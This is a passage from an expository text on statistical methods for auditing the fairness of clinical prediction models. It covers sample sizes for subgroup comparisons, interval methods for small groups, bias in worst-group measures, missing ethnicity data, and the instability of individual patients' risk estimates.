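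*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is software that enforces such minimums by using data held back from training to set a separate threshold for each group. Delaney and colleagues tested it on recognising 26 attributes in photographs of faces, with equal attention to men and women. With a minimum sensitivity of 90% in each group, accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 77.6% for an ordinary model whose single threshold they shifted until both groups met the minimum. At a minimum of 50%, the figures were 89.9% and 89.0%. They consider this kind of guarantee more clinically relevant than standard parity measures, but the experiment involved no patients.

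Separate thresholds also bring back the problem that two patients with the same estimated risk can be treated differently. A hospital can avoid this by using a single threshold for everyone and lowering it until the worst-served group reaches the minimum. In the example, this would probably find more cases in both groups, but most of the extra false positives could be in group A because it is nine times as large. If meeting the minimum takes more follow-up appointments than the hospital can offer, the hospital needs a better model for group B before it can rely on one.

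## How many patients a group comparison needs

Averages become steadier as they cover more patients, which supporters of group measures cite as an advantage over comparisons between individuals. But a comparison between two groups is no steadier than the less certain of its two averages. That is usually the smaller group's, and several measures use only a fraction of that group's patients. In the hospital example, 10,000 patients are just enough to detect the ten-point gap in sensitivity. A hospital with 1,000 patients would usually miss it.

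### Why the number of cases matters

Group B has 1,000 patients, but only 200 of them have the outcome, and the group's sensitivity depends on those 200 cases alone. In *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits on simulated clinical data, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) conclude that the effective sample size for a gap in sensitivity is the number of cases in the smaller group.

A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty. If the hospital drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The simplest version, the Wald interval, is

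gap ± 1.96 × √[TPR_A(1 − TPR_A)/c_A + TPR_B(1 − TPR_B)/c_B]

where TPR is each group's sensitivity and c is its number of cases. With 900 cases in group A and 200 in group B, the gap is 10 points with an interval of about 3 to 17. The model probably does miss more cases in group B, but the difference could be small or very large.

Group B contributes about 86% of the variance, the quantity under the square root, so testing more patients from group A would narrow the interval only slightly. Even with an unlimited number of them, the interval would still run from about 4 to 16 points.

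With 1,000 patients in the same proportions, group B has 20 cases, so a single patient changes its sensitivity by five points. The interval now runs from about −12 to 32. If the true gap is 10 points, nearly one in five samples of this size would show the model doing better in group B. The measured gap would have to be about 22 points or more for the interval to exclude zero, which would make the gap statistically significant. Small hospitals would therefore usually miss the gap, and those that found it would report more than twice its true size.

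Demographic parity is easier to measure because every patient counts and the hospital doesn't need to know who has the outcome. The table compares the four gaps in the example:

| Measure | Gap | 95% interval, 10,000 patients | 95% interval, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 9 points | 6 to 12 | 0 to 18 |
| Sensitivity | 10 points | 3 to 17 | −12 to 32 |
| False-positive rate | 5 points | 2 to 8 | −3 to 13 |
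| Positive predictive value | 7 points | 0 to 13 | −14 to 28 |

The false-positive rate is also fairly steady, because most patients don't have the outcome. Demographic parity has the narrowest interval relative to its gap, but it is usually the wrong target when a disease really is more common in one group.

### Calculating the sample size

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of patients an audit needs:

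n = (z_{1−α/2} + z_{1−β})² × (σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)) / (τ − U_tol)²

Its terms are:

- n is the total number of patients, and p₁ is the share who come from group 1.
- α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. At the usual 5%, z_{1−α/2} is 1.96.
- 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a gap if it exists. At 80%, z_{1−β} is 0.84.
- τ is the true gap that the audit should be able to detect, and U_tol is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate, which can be zero.
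- σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the measure in the two groups, per patient tested.

For sensitivity, σ² is TPR(1 − TPR)/prevalence, with the division by prevalence needed because only cases count. The same reasoning applies to the other measures. If s is the share of patients flagged, the variance for demographic parity is s(1 − s). Positive predictive value covers only flagged patients, so its variance is PPV(1 − PPV)/s. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the outcome, has a variance of NPV(1 − NPV)/(1 − s).

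In the example, σ² for sensitivity is 0.16/0.1 = 1.6 in group A and 0.21/0.2 = 1.05 in group B. With 90% of patients from group A and no tolerance, the hospital needs

7.85 × (1.6/0.9 + 1.05/0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 9,640 patients

Detecting the nine-point gap in the share of patients flagged requires about 2,020 patients. Detecting the five-point gap in false-positive rates requires about 5,350, and detecting the seven-point gap in positive predictive value requires about 19,100, nearly twice as many as the hospital has.

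An auditor who can choose whom to include needs far fewer patients. The total is smallest when p₁ = σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂), which here means taking 55% of patients from group A. The hospital would then need about 4,100 patients for the sensitivity gap. But 1,840 of them would have to come from group B, and the hospital has only 1,000, so it would need to work with other hospitals or wait for more.

How many more patients the sensitivity gap needs than the demographic parity gap depends heavily on how common the outcome is. With the best allocation for each measure, the hospital needs about six times as many. In Singh and colleagues' example, a model predicted high income for 35% of Black and 44% of White Americans in their data. That 9-point gap needed 855 people, while an 11-point gap in sensitivity needed 1,379, only 1.6 times as many.

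An audit needs more patients when the hospital tolerates a small gap, because auditors must then show that the true gap exceeds the tolerance. If the hospital would accept a difference of five points, auditors need about 38,500 patients to detect that a ten-point gap exceeds it.

An auditor may care more about measuring a group's results precisely than about passing a significance test. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* takes this approach for measures that depend on a decision threshold. To estimate group B's sensitivity to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 320 cases from group B, which means including about 1,600 of the group's patients.

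Many studies fall well short of such numbers. Riley and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, warn that many external validation studies, which test a model on new data, are too small to give reliable answers. Dividing the patients into groups makes each sample smaller still. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, say that researchers should be expected to check performance by sex and ethnic group, especially when samples are large enough.

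Collins and colleagues also advise against randomly setting aside part of the data for testing, a common practice that makes the problem worse. If the hospital's developer trained the model on 70% of the 10,000 patients and tested it on the rest, the test would include only 60 of group B's cases, and the interval for the sensitivity gap would run from about −3 to 23 points. Collins and colleagues prefer to use all the data for development and estimate performance by resampling, unless the model takes too long to retrain.

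### What to conclude when no gap appears

With 1,000 patients, an audit has about a 15% chance of detecting the ten-point gap, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that there is no gap. Roy and colleagues list three explanations for such a result, which cannot be told apart from the result alone: there is no disparity, the auditor looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small.

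Significance is also a poor guide to which gaps are largest. Roy and colleagues audited models for 16 simulated diseases across 15 patient characteristics, such as income and insurance. For each characteristic, they counted the diseases with a significant gap. The rank correlation between that count and the size of the gap was only 0.56, because a large gap in a small group can fail a significance test that a modest gap in a large group passes.

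One sensible practice is to report power along with the result. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's audit of its own software for deciding whether a health insurer should approve treatment in advance. The auditors calculated the power of each comparison and required at least 80% before concluding that there was no meaningful disparity. They treated results with lower power as inconclusive.

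An auditor can also change where the burden of proof falls. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, compare two rules for checking that a model reaches a minimum standard in every group. Their "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that some group falls below the standard. Their "pessimist" rejects it unless the data show that every group exceeds the standard. Both use the range

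m ± 1.64 × √[m(1 − m)/n]

where m is the group's result and n is the number of people it covers. The optimist compares the top of the range with the standard, and the pessimist compares the bottom.

Suppose the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 75%. Group B's estimated sensitivity is 70%, and with 200 cases the range around it is 64.7% to 75.3%. The optimist, who goes by the top of the range, accepts the model by 0.3 percentage points, while the pessimist, who goes by the bottom, rejects it. With 20 cases the range widens to 53% to 87%, so the optimist would accept the model even if the hospital required 85%.

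Under the optimist's rule, a developer can therefore benefit from having little data on a group. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect on common fairness datasets and did not find it, because models generally improved as the training data grew. But that finding concerns only training data. A developer with a finished model can still avoid an unfavorable result by testing it on few patients from the group it serves worst.

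The pessimist's rule is better for a model that doctors will use to find disease, because otherwise patients in small groups bear the risk of the missing evidence. But a good model will often fail this rule simply because a group is small, and withholding the model could harm the same patients. A hospital could reasonably use such a model with extra checks while it collects more data on the group.

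### A subgroup of four patients

Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease*, provide a clinical example. Their model predicts which patients will not respond to infliximab, a common drug for this inflammatory bowel disease. They explored its fairness in a validation set of 97 patients, of whom 25 did not respond. Non-responders are the cases here, so sensitivity is the share of non-responders whom the model identified. The last column gives intervals calculated from these counts:

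| Age | Patients | Non-responders | Identified | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 66% |
| 16 to 40 | 71 | 19 | 10 | 53% | 32% to 73% |
| 40 and over | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |

In this sample, the model found every non-responder in the oldest group and none in the youngest, the largest possible gap in sensitivity. But its overall sensitivity of 56% lies within all three intervals, so the results are compatible with equal sensitivity at every age. Jiang and colleagues rightly draw no firm conclusion about fairness.

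Other measures for the youngest group look excellent. Accuracy was 91%, because the model predicted that all 22 patients would respond and 20 did. The AUROC was 1, because the two non-responders had the highest predicted risks of non-response in the group, although both risks were below the threshold. With only two non-responders, the same predictions can look perfect on one measure and useless on another.

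The table uses Wilson intervals, which remain sensible when a rate is 0% or 100%. The Wald interval would have zero width for the youngest and oldest groups, implying complete certainty from two and four patients. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball*, a study of development and injury risk in young athletes, uses Wilson intervals for subgroup sensitivity for this reason. Wilson intervals are easy to calculate, and clinical studies with few cases should use them routinely.

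### Why the worst of many groups looks worse than it is

Chance also distorts the result when an auditor compares many groups and reports the worst. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in each of ten groups, and each group has 20 cases. On average, the lowest measured sensitivity will be about 66% and the highest about 93%, a gap of 27 points when the true gap is zero.

The error shrinks as each group gets larger. With 200 cases in each group, the expected lowest result is about 76%. The error grows with the number of groups, and with fifty groups of 20 cases, the expected lowest result is about 58%. Minimax fairness has the same weakness because it depends on identifying the group with the highest error.

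Lum, Zhang and Bower show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that the problem affects many common summaries of how much a model's performance varies between groups. They prove that several of these, including the largest difference, have an expected value higher than the true one. In simulations, they found the same upward bias in every summary they considered. Two audits are therefore hard to compare if one uses three broad ethnic categories and the other uses fifteen, since the same model will tend to appear less fair in the second.

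Calibration has a similar problem. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that standard measures of calibration error give higher values in smaller groups even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose ten patients each have a predicted risk of 10%, and the prediction is exactly right. The share who have the outcome will still differ from 10% by about seven percentage points on average. For 1,000 such patients, the average difference is less than one point. In the paper's case studies, the results for small groups were often too uncertain to support any statement about unfairness.

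A partial correction exists for the variance between groups. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describes a method that statisticians have long used to combine medical studies:

corrected variance = variance of the group results − average squared standard error

If the corrected variance is negative, the auditor replaces it with zero. In the example with ten equal groups, chance alone produces a variance of about 0.008, and the average squared standard error is also about 0.008, so the corrected variance is close to zero. The method estimates how much groups differ overall, but it can't identify which group the model performs badly for.

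*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a set of image benchmarks, suggests averaging the scores of the three worst-performing groups instead of using only the worst group's score. In its tests with 64 groups, choosing models by this average almost always gave fairer results. The average is less sensitive to one group scoring badly by chance, but a hospital that used it could overlook a serious problem in a single group.

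### Intersections and repeated tests

Checking combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, can reveal unfairness that separate checks miss, but each added attribute splits the patients into smaller groups. Combining n yes-or-no attributes gives 2ⁿ groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for a European audit that covers three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, even without age. If the hospital's 10,000 patients were spread evenly over these groups, each would contain about four.

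Groups can be small even when patients are divided by a single attribute. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* uses data on 20,413 patients to study acute kidney injury. A standard calculation gives a minimum of 511 patients for building the model. A random sample of that size would include about 370 White patients, 40 Black patients, 18 Hispanic patients and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the outcome. A sample large enough to build the model can therefore be far too small for a fairness check.

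*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two kinds of clinical model, random forest and logistic regression, within 156 patient subgroups. Of these, 57 had enough patients for an adequately powered comparison.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model is fair to all ten groups and an auditor runs an independent test at the 5% level on each, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will wrongly indicate unfairness. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten tests, it would raise the number of patients needed to detect the example's sensitivity gap from 9,640 to about 16,300. Roy and colleagues use the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps.

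Kearns and colleagues, who coined the term "fairness gerrymandering", dealt with small groups by multiplying each gap by the group's share of the population. A ten-point gap in a group with a tenth of the patients then counts as one point. This makes the statistics manageable, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for small groups, many of which have historically faced discrimination. If the limit is one point, the weighted gap for a group with less than 1% of patients can never exceed it.

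The weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate in one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap becomes 0.14, although the model treats the group no worse than before. These objections are convincing, because a small sample should make us less certain about a group's results but doesn't justify accepting worse ones.

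### Intervals and tests for small groups

The bootstrap is a popular way of calculating intervals because it works for almost any measure. An auditor draws patients at random from the test data, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. The auditor then recalculates the gap, repeats the process many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

It fails in very small groups because it can only reuse the patients it has. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compared three kinds of interval on American income data. The table shows the difference between each group's share of high-income predictions and everyone else's, in percentage points:

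| People in the group | Wald interval | Bootstrap interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For the group of two, the Wald and bootstrap intervals are barely one percentage point wide. If neither person has a high-income prediction, nobody in any bootstrap sample will have one either, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty in the group's rate. The Bayesian interval is 68 percentage points wide, which much better reflects how little can be learned from two people. With hundreds of people, the three methods give nearly the same interval.

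The Bayesian method starts by counting the people with favourable and unfavourable predictions inside and outside the group. It adds one imaginary person to each of these four counts, which keeps every rate away from 0% and 100%. A computer then draws many sets of rates that are plausible given these counts, calculates the gap for each set and takes the middle 95% of the gaps.

Ferrara and colleagues combine the two approaches in a size-adaptive test, which uses the Wald interval if all four counts are at least 30 and the Bayesian interval otherwise. In the income data, lowering the cut-off from 30 to 1, so that the test used the Wald interval in nearly every case, raised the number of detected violations from 1,097 to 1,159. The number was almost the same for any cut-off of 10 or more.

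The test also shows when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If 30% of the population gets an unfavourable prediction, at least six people in a group of ten must get one for the group to count as disadvantaged. If 90% of the population gets one, even a group whose members all get one must have at least 35 people to count. This matters in medicine because most models flag only a minority of patients. If a flag brings extra care and only 10% of patients are flagged, a hospital could deny that care to every member of a group of 30 and the test would not detect it.

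Another option is to pool small groups. The crudest form merges them into a category such as "non-White", which gives a more stable estimate but can hide differences within the category. Partial pooling, or shrinkage, keeps the groups separate and moves each group's result towards the overall average, adjusting the smallest groups most. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* recommends shrinkage or a small-sample correction after finding that simple intervals were too narrow for groups of fewer than about 100 patients.

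Suppose the overall sensitivity is 80% and true sensitivities typically differ between groups by about five points. A group with an observed sensitivity of 65% would get an adjusted estimate of about 76% if it had 20 cases, but about 69% if it had 200. Adjusted estimates are more accurate on average across groups, but they understate the harm to a small group that the model really serves badly, so an auditor should report the unadjusted figure as well.

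### Training that ignores uncertain gaps

Noise can also cause problems when a model is trained to reduce gaps, because the algorithm may make predictions worse for everyone to remove a difference that arose by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a method called SAFER that penalises only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain, measured as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. In the example, the interval for the sensitivity gap is 3 to 17 points with 10,000 patients, so the gap would count as about 3 points. With 1,000 patients, it would count as zero.

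During training, SAFER uses a related test that doesn't require a separate estimate of the standard error. If the penalty were based on the gap divided by its standard error, an algorithm could reduce the penalty by making the standard error larger, without helping anyone.

The researchers simulated data to test how many people are needed to detect a known gap in sensitivity. The model's sensitivity was 85% in a very large reference group and 70% in several small groups. When a small group was designed to include 5 people with the outcome, the test detected the 15-point gap in about 9% of runs. This rose to 52% with 30 people and 95% with 120. Detecting a smaller gap, or using a smaller reference group, would require more people.

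SAFER helped avoid fitting noise. In the smallest groups, with about six such people each, an ordinary fairness penalty reduced the gap by 9.0 points in the training data but by only 3.7 in new data. SAFER reduced it by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 in new data, with similar overall prediction error. This is encouraging, but the matched comparisons showed no statistically significant differences between the methods, and none of the data came from patients.

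The main weakness of SAFER's design is that it largely leaves a real gap in a small group uncorrected when the data can't confirm the gap. In a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, the test found an average of 0.3 significant gaps among 31 subgroups. The model may have been fair to all of them, or the subgroups may have been too small for the test to detect gaps, since they averaged 11 people with the outcome in the training data.

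The researchers recommend treating such groups as unresolved and reporting their raw gaps, intervals and sizes. They suggest collecting more data, pooling groups or adopting policies that don't depend on statistical significance. They also recommend looking for other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works and which features it uses. For example, a hospital could check whether a model relies on health-care costs, a fault it can find without data from patients in the affected group.

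### Missing and misrecorded race and ethnicity

All these calculations require the hospital to know each patient's group. In the kidney injury data, ethnicity was unknown for 2,237 patients (11%), more than the 1,584 recorded as Black.

Leaving these patients out can change the result. Suppose the hospital has no recorded group for 20 of group B's 200 cases. If the model flagged all 20, sensitivity among the remaining 180 would be 67%. If it flagged none of them, sensitivity would be 78%. The apparent gap with group A could therefore be from 2 to 13 points, even if every other record were correct. Anterior's auditors kept such patients in a separate "Unknown" category when they adjusted their results for other characteristics. This preserves the sample and makes the missing data visible, but it can't show how the model performs in the groups these patients belong to.

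Random errors in recorded group membership usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose the hospital records 10% of patients in each group as belonging to the other. The cases recorded as group B would then consist of 180 from group B and 90 from the much larger group A. The model's sensitivity among these cases would be 73%, and the apparent gap would fall from 10 points to 6.4. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 17,500 patients instead of 9,640. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the underestimate.

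When patients' groups aren't recorded, some auditors estimate the probability that each patient belongs to each group. A patient with a 70% probability of belonging to group B then counts as 0.7 of a patient in that group and 0.3 in the other. *De-biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that this method biases estimates of measures such as the false-positive and false-negative rates unless the probabilities are perfectly accurate. It derives a formula for the bias, which depends on two quantities that an auditor can vary to see how far the true gap between groups might be from the estimate. A hospital that estimates its patients' ethnicity should publish the resulting range of gaps beside the confidence interval, because the interval covers only sampling uncertainty.

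## What data individual measures need, and how stable one patient's risk estimate is

To compare sensitivity between groups, a hospital needs each patient's group and outcome, and it often lacks one or the other. Checking the similarity condition behind individual fairness requires neither. *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* defines this condition using only a distance between patients' features and a distance between their predictions. A hospital could therefore check it for newly admitted patients before their outcomes are known, even if their ethnicity has not been recorded.

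| Measure | Group labels | Recorded outcomes | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in sensitivity | Yes | Yes | None |
| Similarity condition | No | No | Patients' features and an agreed similarity measure |
| Similarity condition with a learned measure | No | No | Patients' features and experts' judgements about them |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes | No | Patients' features and a causal model |

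Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that counterfactual fairness can't be applied directly when the protected attribute is missing. The definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't use recorded outcomes, though a developer may need them to build the causal model.

Without outcome data, a hospital can't tell whether consistent predictions are also correct. It needs group labels to adjust the similarity measure for a group's disadvantage, as Binns proposes. Wang and colleagues also warn that enforcing the condition on everyone can restrict predictions for some groups more than others, which a hospital can't detect without group labels.

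### What it takes to learn a similarity measure

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, shows how to build a similarity measure from an expert's answers while asking few difficult questions:

1. Choose one patient as a reference.
2. Ask the expert which of two other patients is more like the reference, and repeat until all the patients are in order.
3. Ask for a numerical distance at a few points in that order, and fill in the rest.
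4. Take the distance between any two patients to be the difference between their distances from the reference.

A group of 1,000 patients forms about 500,000 pairs, but sorting the patients takes fewer than 10,000 comparisons. At ten seconds per comparison, a clinician would need less than 28 hours. At the same rate, the answers that Olson and colleagues simulated would take more than 2,300 hours.

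The method never overestimates a distance by more than a small margin that the developer chooses. A model that satisfies the similarity condition with the estimated distances therefore also satisfies it with the true ones, within that margin. But the estimates can be far too low. If the reference patient has normal blood pressure, a patient with very low pressure and one with very high pressure may be equally far from the reference. Their estimated distance would be 0, and the model would have to treat them alike. Using several references reduces this problem but requires asking the expert more questions. The method also assumes that the expert is free of explicit bias and that, if there are several experts, they all agree.

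Researchers have tried learning a similarity measure from people's judgments outside medicine. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, asked 29 Americans who had served on juries to rate how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty gave usable answers, taking about 71 minutes each on average, or roughly 24 hours in total. The researchers treated defendants with similar ratings as similar. The learned measures were only slightly better than a plain distance between features at predicting a defendant's rating, but clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was more like a third.

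The cost was modest, but the participants often disagreed about what to do. Among defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, one participant would have granted bail to 76.5% and others to none. A measure learned from clinicians who differed this much might represent an average that few of them accept.

Developers can also define the similarity measure themselves. In *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, a study of lumbar spine surgery, the model adds up weighted differences between patients' features to find the 50 earlier patients most similar to the current one. The matches were about equally close whatever the patient's age, sex, education or native language. Checking this is useful because a group with only distant matches would get poor comparisons. The researchers used the measure to show patients likely results, not to test fairness,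 and they note that the field lacks settled definitions of similarity.

### What "unstable" can mean

Xu and colleagues argued that comparing individual patients can give unstable conclusions. Whether this is true depends on what varies.

If the model and similarity measure are fixed, checking whether two given patients are treated alike involves no sampling error. In the earlier chest-pain example, the two men with risks of 18% and 30% fail the condition, and testing another 10,000 patients won't change that. Checking a sample of patients can prove that a model violates the condition, but not that every future pair will meet it.

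An average consistency score usually has little sampling error because every patient contributes to it. Suppose the score is 0.93 for 1,000 patients, and the patients' differences from their neighbours have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The 95% interval is then about 0.926 to 0.934, though it may be somewhat wider because patients share neighbours. In the hospital example, which had the same number of patients, the interval for the sensitivity gap was much wider, from −12 to 32 percentage points.

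The model can vary a great deal with its training data, and one trained on another sample would have given the same patient a different risk estimate. This instability is a serious problem for individual patients, but individual measures don't cause it. A hospital that checks only group averages relies on the same unstable estimates without seeing how unstable they are.

### Four levels of stability

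Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish four levels at which a model's estimates can be stable:

1. The average estimated risk in the whole population.
2. The distribution of estimated risks, including how widely they are spread.
3. The estimates for a subgroup, such as women or an ethnic minority.
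4. The estimate for an individual.

They illustrated these levels with simulated data in which half the population had the outcome. They drew 1,000 training samples of 100 people each, built a model from each sample and applied all the models to the same 100,000 people. In 95% of the models, the average estimated risk was between about 42% and 58%. For a low-risk subgroup, the average was mostly between 10% and 30%. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the estimates ranged from 14% to 85%.

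That last range covers the most extreme of 1,000 models, each built from a very small sample. But individual estimates still varied widely with samples of 385 people, the recommended minimum in this example, because that minimum is meant to achieve only the first two levels. Even with 5,000 people, an estimate for someone with a true risk of 50% could be wrong by about ten percentage points.

A developer with only one dataset can check stability by bootstrapping, which means repeating the entire model-building process on at least 200 samples drawn with replacement from the data, then comparing each patient's new estimates with the original one. Riley and Collins did this for models predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack. With 40,830 patients, the new estimates differed from the original by 0.3 percentage points on average. With 300 patients, the average difference was 3 points,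 and the new estimates for a patient originally at 50% ranged from 10% to 80%.

The same check can test fairness. In a model built from 752 of these patients, the average difference was 1.7 points for men and 2.7 for women. Riley and Collins saw no immediate concern because the gap between men and women was small. They suggested it may have arisen because women had slightly higher estimated risks, which tend to be less stable than risks close to zero.

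The choice of method also matters. With the same 752 patients, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an average difference of 4.7 points with the software's default settings and 1.9 points with shallower trees.

### How sample size affects one patient's estimate

Bootstrapping requires data and a model. In part 1 of *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues show how to predict the uncertainty before building the model. For logistic regression, the variance of a patient's estimated log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], is

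variance = x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

Its three parts are:

- n is the number of patients used to build the model.
- I is the unit information, the average amount that one patient's data reveal about the model's coefficients. It is the population average of p(1 − p)xᵀx, where p is the patient's risk.
- x is the list of the patient's own predictor values, preceded by a 1 for the model's intercept.

The 95% interval is the estimated log-odds plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its variance, converted back to a risk. Halving the interval's width on the log-odds scale takes four times as many patients. The same model can give two patients very different intervals, because the data contain less information about someone with an unusual combination of predictors.

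The simplest case is a model whose only predictor is the patient's group. The variance for group g is 1/[n_g p_g(1 − p_g)], where n_g is the number of patients in the group and p_g is their risk. Suppose the hospital builds such a model from 900 patients in group A, with a risk of 10%, and 100 in group B, with a risk of 20%. The interval is about 8% to 12% for a patient in group A and 13% to 29% for one in group B.

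How narrow an interval must be depends on the decision threshold. Riley and colleagues describe a model for foot ulcers in people with diabetes, with three yes-or-no predictors: loss of feeling, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. The standard minimum sample is 453 patients. With that sample, the interval for patients with a true risk of 49% would be 28% to 70%. Making every patient's interval at most ten percentage points wide would take 9,126 patients. But if doctors give preventive treatment from a risk of 6%, a patient anywhere between 28% and 70% would get it anyway. At a threshold of 20%, more patients would have intervals that cross the threshold, and Riley and colleagues suggest a sample of about 1,224.

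### Unequal uncertainty between ethnic groups

The researchers also applied the method to acute kidney injury in intensive care, using the previous section's dataset of 20,413 patients. With the standard minimum of 511 patients, a patient with a true risk of 20% would typically have an interval of 10% to 40%. With the full dataset, the average interval would be 2.7 percentage points wide.

That model did not include ethnicity as a predictor. Adding it raised the standard minimum to 795 patients and gave the following results. The second column assumes a random sample from the full dataset. Misclassification means the estimate falls on the wrong side of a 10% threshold.

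| Ethnicity | Expected patients out of 795 | Mean width of 95% interval | Mean probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 575 | 13 points | 10% |
| Black | 62 | 24 points | 13% |
| Hispanic | 28 | 29 points | 16% |
| Asian | 20 | 35 points | 19% |

The interval is 17 points wide on average across all patients, but much wider in the smaller groups. These figures come from an assumed model in which every non-White group has a higher risk than White patients. Intervals tend to widen as risks rise towards 50%, so this assumption probably accounts for part of the difference in width.

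If a White patient and an Asian patient each have a true risk of 18%, and a hospital treats patients whose estimated risk is above 20%, the Asian patient is more likely to be treated because their interval is wider. This example assumes that if the developer repeated the study many times, each patient's estimate would follow a normal distribution around 18%, with the average interval width for the patient's group. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are 3.3 percentage points for the White patient and 8.9 for the Asian patient. The threshold is 2 points above the true risk, or 0.60 and 0.22 standard errors respectively, so the chance of an estimate above it is about 27% for the White patient and 41% for the Asian patient.

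Using log-odds, as Riley and colleagues do, changes the first figure from 27% to 28% and leaves the second at 41%. The gap between the two figures is wider for patients further from the threshold. At a true risk of 15%, the normal approximation gives chances of about 7% and 29%. Patients with a true risk of 22% would have the same 27% and 41% chances of being missed.

Patients with the same true risk can therefore get different decisions because of who happened to be in the training data. This is a form of individual unfairness, and it is more likely for patients from groups with small samples. Checking only whether similar patients get similar estimates could miss it, because similar patients in a small group may all get the same wrong estimate.

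Leaving ethnicity out of the model would make the uncertainty more equal across ethnic groups. With 511 patients and no ethnicity, the average interval was 17 points wide for both White and Asian patients. But if ethnicity carries information about risk that the other predictors don't, the estimates for some groups would be consistently too high or too low, and narrower intervals would not make them fairer. Collecting more data from the small groups would allow the model to include ethnicity without making their estimates so uncertain.

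### Recurrence of cancer and lung function

Part 2 of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (December 2025) extends the method to the time until an event, where some patients leave the study before the event occurs. Its main example is breast cancer recurrence within five years. The standard minimum is 355 patients, but about 920 are needed to keep the intervals around individual risk estimates no wider than 20 percentage points for women with a true risk of 30% or less.

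With 920 patients and a threshold of 20%, the average probability of misclassification would be 5.9% for premenopausal women and 3.0% for postmenopausal women. Riley and colleagues link the difference to the smaller number of premenopausal women (26% of the data), but the average intervals around the risk estimates were almost equally wide, at 14 and 13 percentage points. A more likely explanation is that premenopausal women have lower risks under the assumed model, so more of them are near the threshold. If so, extra data would reduce their misclassification less than it would if their intervals were much wider.

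Where risk estimates for a minority group really are less precise, the researchers suggest recruiting more of its members. The developer must then recalibrate the model, because the sample no longer matches the population.

Part 3 of *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (April 2026) covers continuous outcomes. Its example model predicts how much air children can forcibly breathe out from their age, height and sex. The standard minimum sample size is 237 children, but keeping the uncertainty interval around every child's prediction within 0.3 litres takes 694. With 654 children, the intervals were about as precise for girls as for boys, with average widths of 0.122 and 0.125 litres.

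These intervals are for the average result among children of the same age, height and sex. An interval for one child's actual result would be about 1.63 litres wide, and even training on 100 million children would hardly narrow it. A larger sample can make a prediction more stable, but children who match on all three characteristics would still have different results.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

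Even with the same data, developers can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual patients. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used five methods to predict deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 6,087 patients with suspicious symptoms. All five models used the same six predictors, and their AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.84. At a threshold of 2%, one patient's result depended on the method:

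| Method | Estimated risk | Flagged at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 1.1% | No |
| Ridge regression | 2.8% | Yes |
| Neural network | 1.2% | No |
| Random forest | 0% | No |
| Support vector machine | 10% | Yes |

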